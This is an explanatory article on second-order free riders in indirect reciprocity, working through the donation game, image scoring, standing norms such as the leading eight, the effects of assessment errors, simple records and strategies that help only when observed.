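# Second-order free riders in indirect reciprocity

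## The donation game, reputations and the two kinds of free rider

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation based on reputation. People help those who have helped others and refuse those who have not, which gives everybody a reason to help when others can see. In direct reciprocity, the same two people meet repeatedly, and the one who received a favour returns it. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from a third party, who may never have met the helper. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and argued that moral systems grow out of such exchanges. Most of the later theory belongs to evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread or die out in a population when those that earn more become more common.

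A population whose members decide whom to help based on reputation can often exclude people who never help, but it has more trouble with people who help everybody, including defectors. The literature calls both groups free riders.

### The donation game

Most models of indirect reciprocity use the donation game. Two players meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient. If the donor helps, the donor loses c and the recipient gains b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses ("defects"), neither gains or loses anything. The examples below use b = 3 and c = 1, as in Okada (2020), *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*. Players play many rounds with changing partners, sometimes as donor and sometimes as recipient, so it is convenient to add up a player's payoffs from one turn in each role.

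If everyone helps, everyone earns 3 − 1 = 2, and if nobody helps, everyone earns 0, so the population as a whole does better when everyone helps. Suppose a share x of the players help everyone and the rest never help. Each player meets a helping donor with probability x and so receives 3x on average as recipient. Helpers also lose 1 as donors, so they earn 3x − 1 while defectors earn 3x. Defectors earn 1 more than helpers whatever x is, even when nearly everyone helps, so defection spreads until no helpers are left.

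### What reputation changes

Now suppose that players know something about each other's past. A conditional cooperator (some papers say "discriminator") helps recipients it considers good and refuses those it considers bad. In a population of conditional cooperators with full knowledge of each other, a lone defector soon gets a bad reputation, and no one helps it. It still saves the cost of 1 but loses the benefit of 3, so it earns 0 while the conditional cooperators earn 2.

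Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, dropped the assumption of full knowledge. Each player knows the reputations of only a fraction q of the others, and conditional cooperators donate to players whose reputations they don't know. A lone defector then receives 3 from each donor who doesn't know its reputation, or 3(1 − q) on average. This is less than the conditional cooperators' 2 when q is above 1/3. The general condition is q > c/b, which Nowak and Sigmund compare to Hamilton's rule for altruism among kin, where relatedness must exceed the same ratio. The game must also last long enough for a bad reputation to reduce a defector's payoff. By their formula, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 2 if everyone knows everyone's reputation and 5 if q is one half.

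In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), where simulated agents learn their behaviour, the condition becomes γq > c/b, where γ is the weight agents give to future payoffs. At γ = 0.9, this raises the threshold for q from 0.33 to 0.37.

Conditional cooperators have a harder time against many defectors than against one, though. Take q = 1/2 and a population in which a share x are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors, and assume for the moment that refusing to help a defector does not harm the refuser's reputation. Conditional cooperators receive 3x. They help every good recipient and the half of the defectors they cannot identify, at a total cost of x + (1 − x)/2. Defectors receive 3x/2 at no cost. Conditional cooperators therefore do better only if x is more than one half. Below that, defectors take over. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in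 indirect reciprocity*, describes the contest between the two as bistable, meaning that which one wins depends on where the population starts.

### Residents, mutants and stability

Theorists usually describe such contests as being between a resident strategy, which nearly everyone uses, and a rare mutant strategy. A resident is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any rare mutant. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) writes this condition as W(p|p) > W(p′|p), where W(p′|p) is the payoff of a mutant p′ among residents who play p.

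Unconditional helpers fail this test, since they earn 2 and a defecting mutant earns 3. Universal defection passes it against a mutant who helps everyone, because the residents earn 0 while the mutant loses 1 each time it helps and gets nothing back. Conditional cooperators with full knowledge pass it against defectors, since they earn 2 and the defectors earn 0.

If a mutant earns exactly what the residents earn, selection favors neither, and the mutant can become common by chance alone. This is called neutral invasion. A claim of stability also applies only to the mutants considered. A strategy that defectors cannot invade may still be open to invasion by others, and Sigmund warns that some well-known stability results cover mutants who act differently from the residents but not mutants who judge differently.

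### Rules for acting and rules for judging

So far, "good" and "bad" have meant only "helps" and "doesn't help". Models define them more precisely by splitting a strategy into an action rule and an assessment rule. The action rule determines whether a donor helps a recipient, given whether the recipient is considered good or bad. The assessment rule determines whether an observer who has watched a donor act judges that donor good or bad. Together, the two rules form a social norm. "Help everyone", "help no one" and "help only the good" are all action rules, and conditional cooperators follow the last one.

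Murase and Hilbe (2024) compare four well-known assessment rules in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*. Each entry below is the observer's new opinion of the donor.

| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
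| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The four rules differ only in how they judge a donor who meets a bad recipient, and together they cover every possible combination of judgements. Image Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so helping is always good and refusing is always bad. A conditional cooperator who refuses to help a defector therefore loses its own good reputation. Simple Standing and Stern Judging both allow justified defection, meaning that a donor can refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation. They differ over a donor who helps a bad recipient, whom observers judge good under Simple Standing and bad under Stern Judging. Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether it helps or refuses.

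Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched the 256 assessment rules that can depend on the act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. They found eight that can each sustain cooperation once the whole population adopts it, and these "leading eight" include Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Sigmund finds it rather odd that, under both of these rules, a bad player becomes good by refusing to help another bad player.

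A first-order assessment rule, such as Image Scoring, uses only the donor's act. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule also uses the donor's. These orders are unrelated to those of first-order and second-order free riders, discussed below.

Observers also make mistakes. The assessment error, μ, is the probability that an observer assigns the opposite of the reputation the norm prescribes. Murase and Hilbe set it at 0.02 in their simulations, so a donor who deserves a good reputation gets one 98% of the time. Some models add a second kind of mistake, in which a donor means to help but fails.

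These errors make conditional cooperators behave differently from players who help everyone. In a population of only these two types with no errors, everyone has a good reputation, so the conditional cooperators never refuse anybody and both types earn the same. With errors, some players have a bad reputation at any given time even though nobody set out to cheat, and the conditional cooperators refuse to help them while the other type still helps.

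### One opinion or many

In models of public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of each player, so it doesn't matter whose opinion of the recipient an observer uses to judge a donor. As Sigmund explains, theorists who use these models assume that one observer sees each act and everyone else adopts that observer's verdict, so not everyone has to see every act. They usually explain the shared verdict by gossip.

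In models of private assessment, players form their own opinions and may disagree. The modeller records these opinions in an image matrix, with a row for each player who judges and a column for each player being judged. The entries in a column are all the same under public assessment but can differ under private assessment, so an observer may judge a refusal by a view of the recipient that the donor does not share. The extreme case is solitary observation, in which only one observer sees each act, so different players' opinions of the same person are independent.

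Nowak and Sigmund had already modelled private reputations in 1998. After each interaction, only the recipient and an average of ten random onlookers updated their view of the donor. With a benefit of b = 1 and a cost of c = 0.1, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population over time in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Nowak and Sigmund attributed the decline to the smaller fraction of a large group that learns about any one act.

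According to Murase and Hilbe, cooperation tends to evolve easily in models with public assessment, and stern norms tend to work best, while in models with private assessment cooperation is often unstable and somewhat lenient norms tend to do better.

### Two kinds of free rider

A first-order free rider takes help and never gives it. This is the defector in the arithmetic above, often written ALLD, for "always defect". A second-order free rider, in the sense that matters most for indirect reciprocity, helps everyone, including defectors, and is written ALLC, for "always cooperate".

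Okada calls unconditional cooperators free riders because they do not punish, and so let defectors in. Suppose one defector enters a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators who all have good reputations. The residents earn 2. The defector gets nothing from conditional cooperators but 3 from every unconditional one, so it earns more than the residents once unconditional cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population. Keeping defectors out therefore requires at least a third of the players to be willing to refuse them help. Unconditional cooperators benefit from this protection without contributing to it.

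Nowak and Sigmund observed this in long simulations with occasional mutation. Conditional cooperators displaced defectors, unconditional cooperators then spread by chance, defectors returned and exploited them, and the cycle started again. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional cooperators.

The term has other senses, and papers switch between them with little warning. The oldest comes from work on collective action and costly punishment, where people can give up some of their own payoff to make a defector worse off. Henrich and Boyd's *Why people punish defectors* (2001) uses "second-order free riders" for people who cooperate in the main activity but do not punish. They have an advantage over punishers because they keep the payoff that punishers give up.

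A second-order free rider can also be someone who avoids the work of finding out who is good. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, consider players who consult everyone's reputations but evade the fee that funds the system. With a fee of 0.3, the value in their worked example, a conditional cooperator who pays the fee would earn 1.7 in the game above, and one who evades it would earn 2.

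*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) uses two of these senses. The introduction describes second-order freeloaders as people who cooperate but avoid the cost of enforcement, while the model treats ALLC, the strategy of helping everyone, as the typical case. Both senses apply to ALLC in that model because the conditional strategy also bears a cost to penalize bad recipients, which ALLC players avoid. The plain donation game has no penalty, so there is no such cost to avoid. From here on, "second-order free rider" without further label means the player who helps everyone.

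### A free rider who pays more

In the plain donation game, a donor punishes a defector by refusing to help, which saves the donor c. So a donor who declines to punish gives up more than one who punishes.

Suppose that one recipient in ten has a bad reputation and that everyone agrees on who they are. An unconditional cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff every time it is the donor. A conditional cooperator refuses to help recipients with bad reputations, so it gives up only 0.9 on average. Before counting any help received, the unconditional cooperator, the so-called second-order free rider, is therefore 0.1 behind for each turn as donor.

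Panchanathan and Boyd built an argument on this saving in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004). In their model, everyone in a group knows everyone else's history. Players who withhold help from those in bad standing resist invasion by players who help indiscriminately, as long as the game continues, help costs something and people sometimes fail to help by mistake. The mistakes are essential because they put some people in bad standing, and discriminating players save by not helping them. Panchanathan and Boyd write, "Instead of bearing a private cost, individuals benefit by withholding aid". On this account, indiscriminate helpers should die out by themselves.

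They don't always, as the cycles in the simulations suggest. A player's payoff is the benefit of the help it gets minus the cost of the help it gives. An unconditional cooperator bears a higher cost than its neighbours, so it can only match their payoff by getting more help. In the example it needs to make up 0.1, and each act of help is worth 3, so donors would have to help it about 3.3 percentage points more often than they help a conditional cooperator. It isn't obvious why conditional cooperators would give better treatment to someone who helps the players they refuse to help than they give each other.

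## Why refusing to help a defector can damage the refuser's own reputation

Under Image Scoring, a conditional cooperator loses its good reputation by refusing to help a defector. Unconditional cooperators never refuse anyone, so they keep their good reputations and receive better treatment. Image Scoring fails even when assessment is public and everyone agrees on reputations, and disagreement adds further problems.

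### The scoring dilemma

In Nowak and Sigmund's original model, every player starts with a score of 0, gains a point for each act of help and loses a point for each refusal, whatever the recipient's score. A player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everyone and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. In one run without mutation, 100 players began with random strategies and had about 2.5 meetings each per generation. By generation 166 every player had k = 0, the most demanding strategy that still helps newcomers.

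Players with k = 0 are conditional cooperators, and refusing to help defectors lowers their own payoff. This is easiest to see with only two scores, good for a player who helped on its last turn as donor and bad for a player who refused. Suppose a donor meets a defector in a population where everyone else is a conditional cooperator. Refusing saves the donor 1 but gives it a bad reputation until its next turn as donor. On average, it will be a recipient once before then and will miss the 3 it would have received. Refusing therefore leaves the donor 2 worse off than helping.

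In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) describes a dilemma in which refusing to help a defector lowers the donor's score, but helping defectors erodes cooperation in the group. Donors can't avoid this dilemma in the standard donation game because they must help or refuse the one recipient they meet. Roberts changes the game so that donors choose whom in their group to help, if anyone. A donor can then pass over a defector and keep its score up by helping somebody else. In Roberts's model, random pairing produced cycles of cooperation and defection, while partner choice produced almost maximal cooperation.

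### From conditional cooperators to defectors in two steps

Nowak and Sigmund also derived the collapse of cooperation analytically. In their simplified model, each generation plays a fixed number of rounds, N, and everyone is a donor once and a recipient once in each round. Conditional cooperators help everyone in the first round, when they know nothing about anybody, and afterwards help only those who helped in the previous round.

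In the first step, the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance even without defectors, because they earn the same as conditional cooperators as long as nobody makes mistakes.

When a defector appears, everyone helps it in the first round, but only the unconditional cooperators help it after that. If b = 3, c = 1, and conditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, the defector earns 3 + 3(N − 1)(1 − y) over a game of N rounds, while everyone else earns 2N. The defector earns more than the others when y is below Nc/((N − 1)b). This threshold is two thirds in a game of two rounds and five twelfths in a game of five rounds, and it approaches one third as the game gets longer. Defectors can therefore spread only after chance has reduced y below the threshold.

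Defectors who can invade a population don't always take it over. In the two-round game, defectors who arrive when y is between one half and two thirds spread at first, mainly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators, who keep helping them in the second round. The share of conditional cooperators therefore rises until defectors earn less than everyone else and die out, leaving more conditional cooperators than before the invasion. Defectors win permanently only if y has fallen below one half. Nowak and Sigmund draw the odd conclusion that defectors succeed only if they invade rarely, because frequent invasions keep pushing y back up to a safe level.

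The two-round game, however, overstates how well conditional cooperators do. They refuse nobody until the second round, and the game ends before anyone can withhold help from them for refusing. In a four-round game, Nowak and Sigmund's formulas give conditional cooperators a lower payoff than unconditional ones whenever some defectors are present and y is above about 0.58. Under these conditions, the scoring dilemma speeds up the first step, because selection as well as chance now works against the players who keep defectors out.

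### What mistakes do to Image Scoring

The discussion so far assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Panchanathan and Boyd added errors in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) and found that Image Scoring could no longer support indirect reciprocity.

In the two-score model, suppose everyone is a conditional cooperator, everyone starts out good, and observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ = 0.02. One mistake gives an innocent player a bad reputation. The next donor who meets that player refuses and becomes bad too, and whoever meets that donor next also refuses. Bad reputations pass from recipient to donor in this way, and only another mistake can clear one or start a new one. If a share h of players are good in one round, 0.98h + 0.02(1 − h) are good in the next. After 17 rounds a quarter of the population is bad, and the share of good players keeps falling towards one half, however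 small μ is, as long as it isn't zero. Conditional cooperators then help each other only half the time and earn 1 instead of 2.

Cooperation recovers more easily from a single shock than from continuing mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund considered an error-free population in which everyone plays k = 0 and scores can be any whole number. They found that it returns to full cooperation unless more than about 74 per cent of the players start with a score below zero.

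With steady errors and two scores, an unconditional cooperator among conditional cooperators is good 98 per cent of the time. It receives 2.94 and gives up 1, and its net payoff of 1.94 is nearly twice that of the residents, so it no longer needs luck to spread. But as its type becomes more common, a good reputation loses value, because unconditional cooperators also help bad players. When conditional cooperators make up a share y of the population, a good reputation brings an extra 3y, and helping raises the chance of having one by 0.96. Helping therefore increases a player's payoff as long as 2.88y is greater than 1, and unconditional cooperators stop spreading when y has fallen to about 0.35.

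At that point helping and refusing give the same payoff, whoever the recipient is. Defectors therefore get the same payoff as everyone else, 1.98, and can increase by neutral invasion. If y falls any lower, they get more than everyone else.

### Justified defection

Under image scoring, observers ignore the reason for a refusal. Panchanathan and Boyd compared image scoring with standing, which allows justified defection, and found that standing makes cooperation evolutionarily stable even with errors. They explain that players who use standing need to know a donor's intention as well as the donor's action. In models with second-order assessment rules, observers infer the intention from the recipient's reputation, so they treat a refusal to help a bad recipient as punishment.

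In the 1980s, before image scoring was proposed, the economist Robert Sugden described a strategy based on standing. It was for a game in which one randomly chosen player needs help each round and all the others can contribute. Everyone starts in good standing and keeps it by helping others in good standing. Sugden saw this as a form of mutual insurance. Nowak and Sigmund noted how the strategy differed from their own image scoring, and called it more sophisticated but vulnerable to errors of perception.

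Ohtsuki and Iwasa's "leading eight" norms all allow justified defection. They agree on most entries, and the table below gives the common core.

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Judgement if the donor helps | Judgement if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | help | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuse | open | good |
| bad | good | help | good | bad |
| bad | bad | depends on the open entries | open | open |

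Each of the three open entries can be good or bad, which gives eight norms. Under two of them, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient can get a good reputation only by helping, and so should help. Under the other six, the donor should refuse.

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) summarizes the common core in four principles. Good players help each other and stay good. A player who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad. A good player can refuse to help a bad recipient and stay good. A bad player can become good again by helping a good recipient. Image Scoring and Shunning each break only the third principle, because under both rules a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes bad.

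Murase and Hilbe looked for every norm that is stable and fully cooperative when errors are very rare. Among norms that assign reputations with certainty, they found the leading eight and sixteen others, which they call the "secondary sixteen". All twenty-four count it as good when a good donor refuses a bad recipient. Under the secondary sixteen, a bad player regains a good reputation by refusing a good recipient, rather than by helping one as under the leading eight. A player who cheats once therefore saves the cost of helping, c, twice, first when it cheats and again when it recovers, and loses the benefit, b, once in between. As a result, the secondary sixteen are stable only if b is more than 2c, while the leading eight need only b greater than c.

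### The two conditions for a stable conditional cooperator

Under public assessment, two inequalities determine whether conditional cooperators can resist every player who acts differently. They apply to first-order and second-order norms, which include all four rules compared earlier.

Among conditional cooperators, a good player receives the benefit b each time it is a recipient, and a bad player receives nothing. A reputation lasts until the player's next turn as donor, when observers assign a new one. Since players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in any meeting, a player is a recipient once, on average, between two turns as donor. A good reputation is therefore worth b.

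Now take a donor facing a recipient. Write R(G,C) for the probability that observers judge the donor good after it helps a good recipient, and R(G,D) for the probability after it refuses one. R(B,C) and R(B,D) are the same for a bad recipient. Helping a good recipient costs c and raises the chance of a good reputation by R(G,C) − R(G,D), which is worth b times as much. So the donor should help good recipients if

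b[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] > c

and should refuse bad ones if

b[R(B,C) − R(B,D)] < c.

When both inequalities hold, the only best way to act is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Murase and Hilbe obtain the same inequalities from their more general model by assuming that opinions agree perfectly. Each inequality makes one kind of free rider worse off than the residents. The one for good recipients applies to unconditional defectors, who differ from the residents only in refusing good recipients, and the one for bad recipients applies to unconditional cooperators, who differ only in helping bad recipients.

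Mutants who judge differently don't need separate treatment here. Under public assessment, a rare mutant's private verdict has no effect on anyone's reputation.

With μ = 0.02, each "good" in an assessment rule becomes a 0.98 probability of being judged good, and each "bad" becomes a 0.02 probability. The table gives the rewards for b = 3 and c = 1, along with the share of players who are good in the long run when everyone is a conditional cooperator.

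| Assessment rule | Reward for helping a good recipient | Reward for helping a bad recipient | Players with a good reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 2.88 | 2.88 | 50% |
| Simple Standing | 2.88 | 0 | 98% |
| Stern Judging | 2.88 | −2.88 | 98% |
| Shunning | 2.88 | 0 | 50% |

Helping costs 1, so the reward for helping a good recipient is high enough under all four rules to keep defectors from invading.

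Image Scoring doesn't give players an incentive to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. Observers don't take the recipient into account, so the reward for helping a bad recipient is the same 2.88, which is more than the cost of 1. Changing b or c doesn't fix this, because players do best to help everyone if 0.96b is more than c, and no one if it is less.

The same argument rules out every other first-order assessment rule, since the two rewards are equal under all of them. Such a rule can at best make both rewards equal to c. Generous Scoring does this by forgiving some refusals at random. With the numbers above, observers would have to judge a refuser good about 65 per cent of the time. Every way of acting then earns the same, so no mutant has an advantage, but any mutant can spread by neutral invasion.

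Simple Standing and Stern Judging satisfy both inequalities and keep almost everyone in good standing. Shunning also satisfies both, so conditional cooperators are stable against mutants under it, but they cooperate only half the time because bad reputations spread from recipients to donors, as they do under Image Scoring.

The inequality for bad recipients also determines how often observers must excuse justified refusals for conditional cooperation to be stable. If helping is always judged good, refusing a good recipient is always judged bad, and observers excuse the refusal of a bad recipient with probability r, then r = 0 gives Image Scoring and r = 1 gives Simple Standing. With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02, conditional cooperators become stable once r is above about 0.65, so observers must excuse most justified refusals but not all of them. Experiments give mixed evidence on whether real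 people do this.

### Exact conditions at any error rate

Much of the earlier work, including the search that produced the leading eight and secondary sixteen, assumed that errors are very rare. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, removed this restriction for public assessment. Their theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for norms up to the third order, in which a donor's own reputation also matters. Donor and recipient can each be good or bad, so there are four possible meetings. For each one, the long-term value of a good reputation is multiplied by how much helping raises the chance of getting one. The product must be greater than c if the norm prescribes helping, and less than c if it prescribes refusing.

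For second-order norms with conditional cooperators, a good reputation is worth b, and the theorem reduces to the two inequalities above. For third-order norms, it can be worth more or less than b. Under Staying, one of the leading eight, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever it does. Bad reputations therefore last a little longer, which raises the value of a good one to about 1.02b when μ = 0.02. Of the eight norms, Staying is stable under the widest range of conditions.

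The theorem also allows for two more kinds of mistake. With probability μe, a donor who means to help fails to, and with probability ε, observers see a refusal as help. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are stable if and only if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)(1 − ε)].

If assessment errors are the only errors and μ = 0.02, the benefit must exceed 1.04 times the cost. If all three error rates are 0.1, it must exceed 1.54 times the cost. In the running example, where b is three times c, both norms would survive assessment errors alone until μ reached one third.

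Simple Standing and Stern Judging have the same threshold, even though Stern Judging is harsher towards people who help defectors, because the threshold comes from the inequality for good recipients, whom both norms treat alike. Under Simple Standing, an unconditional cooperator loses 1 each time it helps a bad recipient. Under Stern Judging, it loses a total of 3.88 because helping also damages its reputation. At μ = 0.02, one recipient in fifty is bad, so the average loss per turn as donor is 0.02 under Simple Standing and about 0.08 under Stern Judging. Both losses shrink towards zero as errors become rarer.

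Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this larger penalty explains why Stern Judging has done so well in evolutionary simulations. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own norm. Strategies that earned more became more common within a tribe. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. Any third-order norm was possible, but in repeated runs at different values of b the tribes converged on Stern Judging, which ignores the donor's own reputation. When Pacheco and colleagues tested norms one at a time, Image Scoring did considerably worse than Stern Judging, Simple Standing and standing.

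### When records hold only a player's own acts

To decide whether a refusal to help was justified, an observer must know the recipient's reputation, which depended on the reputation of someone the recipient met earlier, and so on. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) doubt that many groups have this information unless they keep central records. They ask what a population can achieve if each player's record depends only on that player's own past acts. Seller ratings on eBay work this way, since buyers rate a seller without knowing how the seller's earlier customers behaved.

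The model uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both earn 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator loses l. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff by g when the partner cooperates and by l when the partner defects.

If records hold only a player's own acts, cooperating improves the player's record by the same amount whoever the partner is. Good partners cooperate and bad ones defect, so a player can strictly prefer to cooperate with the good and defect against the bad only if the player gives up less payoff by cooperating with a cooperator (g) than by cooperating with a defector (l). When g is at least as large as l, such records can't support any cooperation that players strictly prefer to keep up.

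The donation game falls on the boundary, where g = l. If each player can help the other, both equal c/(b − c), or 0.5 with b = 3 and c = 1, because helping lowers a donor's payoff by c whatever its partner does. Image Scoring's failure is therefore a special case of a result about a whole class of records, and a longer or more detailed history of a player's own acts wouldn't fix it.

When players give up much less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, simple records can sustain cooperation. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less risky when others join in. They study strategies that count a player's defections. Two players cooperate if both counts are below a limit K, and otherwise both defect. A count that reaches K never drops back below it. Mistakes also add to the count, so K must be high enough to keep honest players below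 it for a reasonable time. It must also be low enough that a player with a clean record can't defect freely for long.

Such strategies can support cooperation if g is less than l/(1 + l). When lives are long and mistakes are rare, the largest possible share of players in good standing is l/(1 + l), or about 71 per cent with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5. This cap exists because the strategies don't remove the scoring dilemma. A player who is one defection away from permanently losing its good record is supposed to defect when it meets a bad partner. It will do so only if it would lose more by cooperating than its record is worth. A good record is worth more when there are more cooperators, so if too many players are in good standing, nobody wants to give up their own standing to punish a defector.

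If l is greater than g, but not by enough to meet this condition, strategies of this type support no cooperation in the limit, though other strategies might. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), a companion paper by the same three economists, lets the record depend on what both players did when they met. A population can then sustain any action that gives players a strictly higher payoff than they could guarantee themselves whatever others do.

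## Mutants that help only to look good

A mutant more opportunistic than either kind of free rider helps only when the reputation it gains is worth more than what it gives up by helping, regardless of whether the recipient deserves help. It might decide based on its own score or on whether there are witnesses. Depending on how others judge it, it can act like an unconditional cooperator, a defector or a conditional cooperator.

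### Watching one's own score

The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pointed out a problem with Image Scoring in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). Helping or refusing affects a donor's future only through the donor's own score, so the recipient's score gives the donor no reason to do either.

A donor's best choice depends on its own score. In Nowak and Sigmund's original game, scores add up over time. If everyone else plays k = 0, they help any recipient whose score is at least 0. A donor with a score of 0 would fall to −1 by refusing, and nobody would help it. A donor with a score of 1 would fall only to 0 and would still get help from everyone. A player can therefore keep getting help while giving as little as possible by helping at 0 and refusing at 1. If b = 3, c = 1, nobody makes mistakes and the game is long, this player gets help every time but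 gives it only every other time. It earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while the residents earn 2.

An unconditional cooperator in the same population earns 2, the same as the residents, so it can spread only by chance. The own-score player spreads by selection. If a share y of the players still follow k = 0 and the rest watch only their own scores, nobody's score falls below 0, so all players receive equal amounts of help. The own-score players give less help, and so earn 0.5 more than the k = 0 players whatever y is. A lone defector in this mixed population gets nothing from the k = 0 players once its score is negative, but the own-score players ignore its score and help it half the time. It earns 1.5(1 − y), against 1 + 1.5y for an own-score player, so it does better than them once y is below one sixth.

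Leimar and Hammerstein simulated a population divided into groups, with some movement between them. The most successful strategy was to help whenever one's own score was below a critical value, whatever the recipient's score. They attributed much of the conditional cooperators' success in the original simulations to genetic drift, random changes in how common each strategy is, which have a larger effect in a small population.

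Nowak and Sigmund had tested "AND" strategies, in which a player helps if the recipient's score is at least k and its own is below h. When everyone knew everyone's score, the most common strategy was k = 0 and h = 1, which adds a check on the recipient to the alternating behaviour described above. When only some players saw each act, the most common h rose to 4, because a donor needs a margin if much of its help goes unnoticed. Players helped in 55 per cent of meetings with full information and 57 per cent with partial information.

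"OR" players help if the recipient's score is at least k or their own is below h, so a player with a low score helps anyone until that score recovers. This produced more cooperation, 70 per cent with full information and 80 per cent without it, but unconditional defection was the most common single strategy because defectors benefited from the indiscriminate help. When strategies could use only the player's own score, players helped in fewer than 0.1 per cent of meetings.

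Cooperation in these simulations therefore depended on players checking the recipient. But an AND player with a score of 0 loses help from others when it refuses a defector, so it would do better to drop the check.

Under Image Scoring with two scores and occasional mistakes, conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators and defectors can all earn the same payoff, and chance then lets the defectors take over. Brandt and Sigmund found in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* (2005) that this still happens if the conditional cooperators follow the OR rule, and so also help when their own score is bad.

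### What good standing changes

The own-score player's strategy of alternating between helping and refusing depends on scores that add up, because the points it gains by helping offset its later refusals. With only two scores, it can't accumulate points. A player that refused when it was good and helped when it was bad would have a good reputation half the time. It would gain 1.5 from others' help and lose 0.5 by helping, for a net payoff of 1, half of what the residents earn.

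Having two scores still doesn't give a player who cares only about its reputation a reason to look at the recipient. Under two-score Image Scoring with an assessment error of 0.02, such a player always cooperates when conditional cooperators make up more than about 35 per cent of the population, and always defects when they make up less.

Leimar and Hammerstein compared image scoring with a strategy of aiming for good standing. They found that this strategy can be evolutionarily stable and that it usually beats image scoring even when it isn't stable. Under the standing rule, the effect of refusing on a donor's reputation depends on the recipient's reputation, so a selfish donor has a reason to check the recipient's reputation.

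*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) interprets the two inequalities for public assessment as comparing the cost of helping now with the help that a better reputation brings later. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, only helping good recipients is worth the cost, so the player refuses to help defectors simply to avoid that cost.

A donor's own reputation can still matter under third-order norms. In two of the leading eight, a bad donor should help even a bad recipient, as an OR player does. This doesn't let defectors invade, because good donors can still refuse to help them without losing their good reputation, and only the few players in bad standing help them.

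### Watching for witnesses

So far, every act has affected the donor's reputation. A donor that knows nobody is looking has no reputational reason to help even a good recipient. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015) modeled this situation in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*. A meeting is public with probability p and private otherwise. Observers always see a public act but see a private one only with probability q, and if nobody sees the act, the donor keeps its reputation. Observers see a share Q = p + (1 − p)q of all acts. Everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad, and the donor knows which kind of meeting it is in.

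An action rule in this model specifies whether to help (C) or refuse (D) a good recipient in public, a bad one in public, a good one in private, and a bad one in private, in that order. This gives 16 action rules. Ohtsuki and colleagues call CDCD "honest" because it helps the good and refuses the bad in both settings, and CDDD "hypocritical" because it does the same in public but refuses everyone in private. Observers can judge public and private acts by different standards, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 assessment rules. The researchers checked every action rule under each of them.

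When an honest player with a good reputation meets a good recipient in private, helping lowers its payoff by c. Refusing avoids this loss but gives the player a bad reputation with probability q. A player with a bad reputation loses b each round until observers see it help someone, which takes 1/Q rounds on average. The expected loss from refusing is therefore qb/Q, and honesty is stable against hypocrisy if this is greater than c, or b/c > Q/q.

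With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all meetings public, honest players earn more than a hypocrite among them only if q, the share of private acts that observers see, is above 0.2. If q is 0.1, the hypocrite has a good reputation 91 per cent of the time, because observers see its public help far more often than its private refusals. It receives 2.73, loses 0.5 by helping and so earns 2.23, while the honest players earn 2. If q is 0.3, its reputation is good only 77 per cent of the time and it earns 1.81.

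The table gives the four cooperative action rules that Ohtsuki and colleagues discuss. Each needs the right assessment rule and a high enough ratio of benefit to cost. The last column gives the number of assessment rules that can support each action rule.

| Action rule | Whom it helps in public | Whom it helps in private | Stable if b/c is above | With b/c = 3 and p = 0.5 | Assessment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
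| CDCD (honest) | the good | the good | Q/q | q above 0.2 | 9 |
| CDDD (hypocritical) | the good | nobody | Q/p | any q | 48 |
| CCCD | everyone | the good | Q/[(1 − p)q] | q above 0.5 | 3 |
| CDCC | the good | everyone | Q/(pq) | q above 0.5 | 3 |

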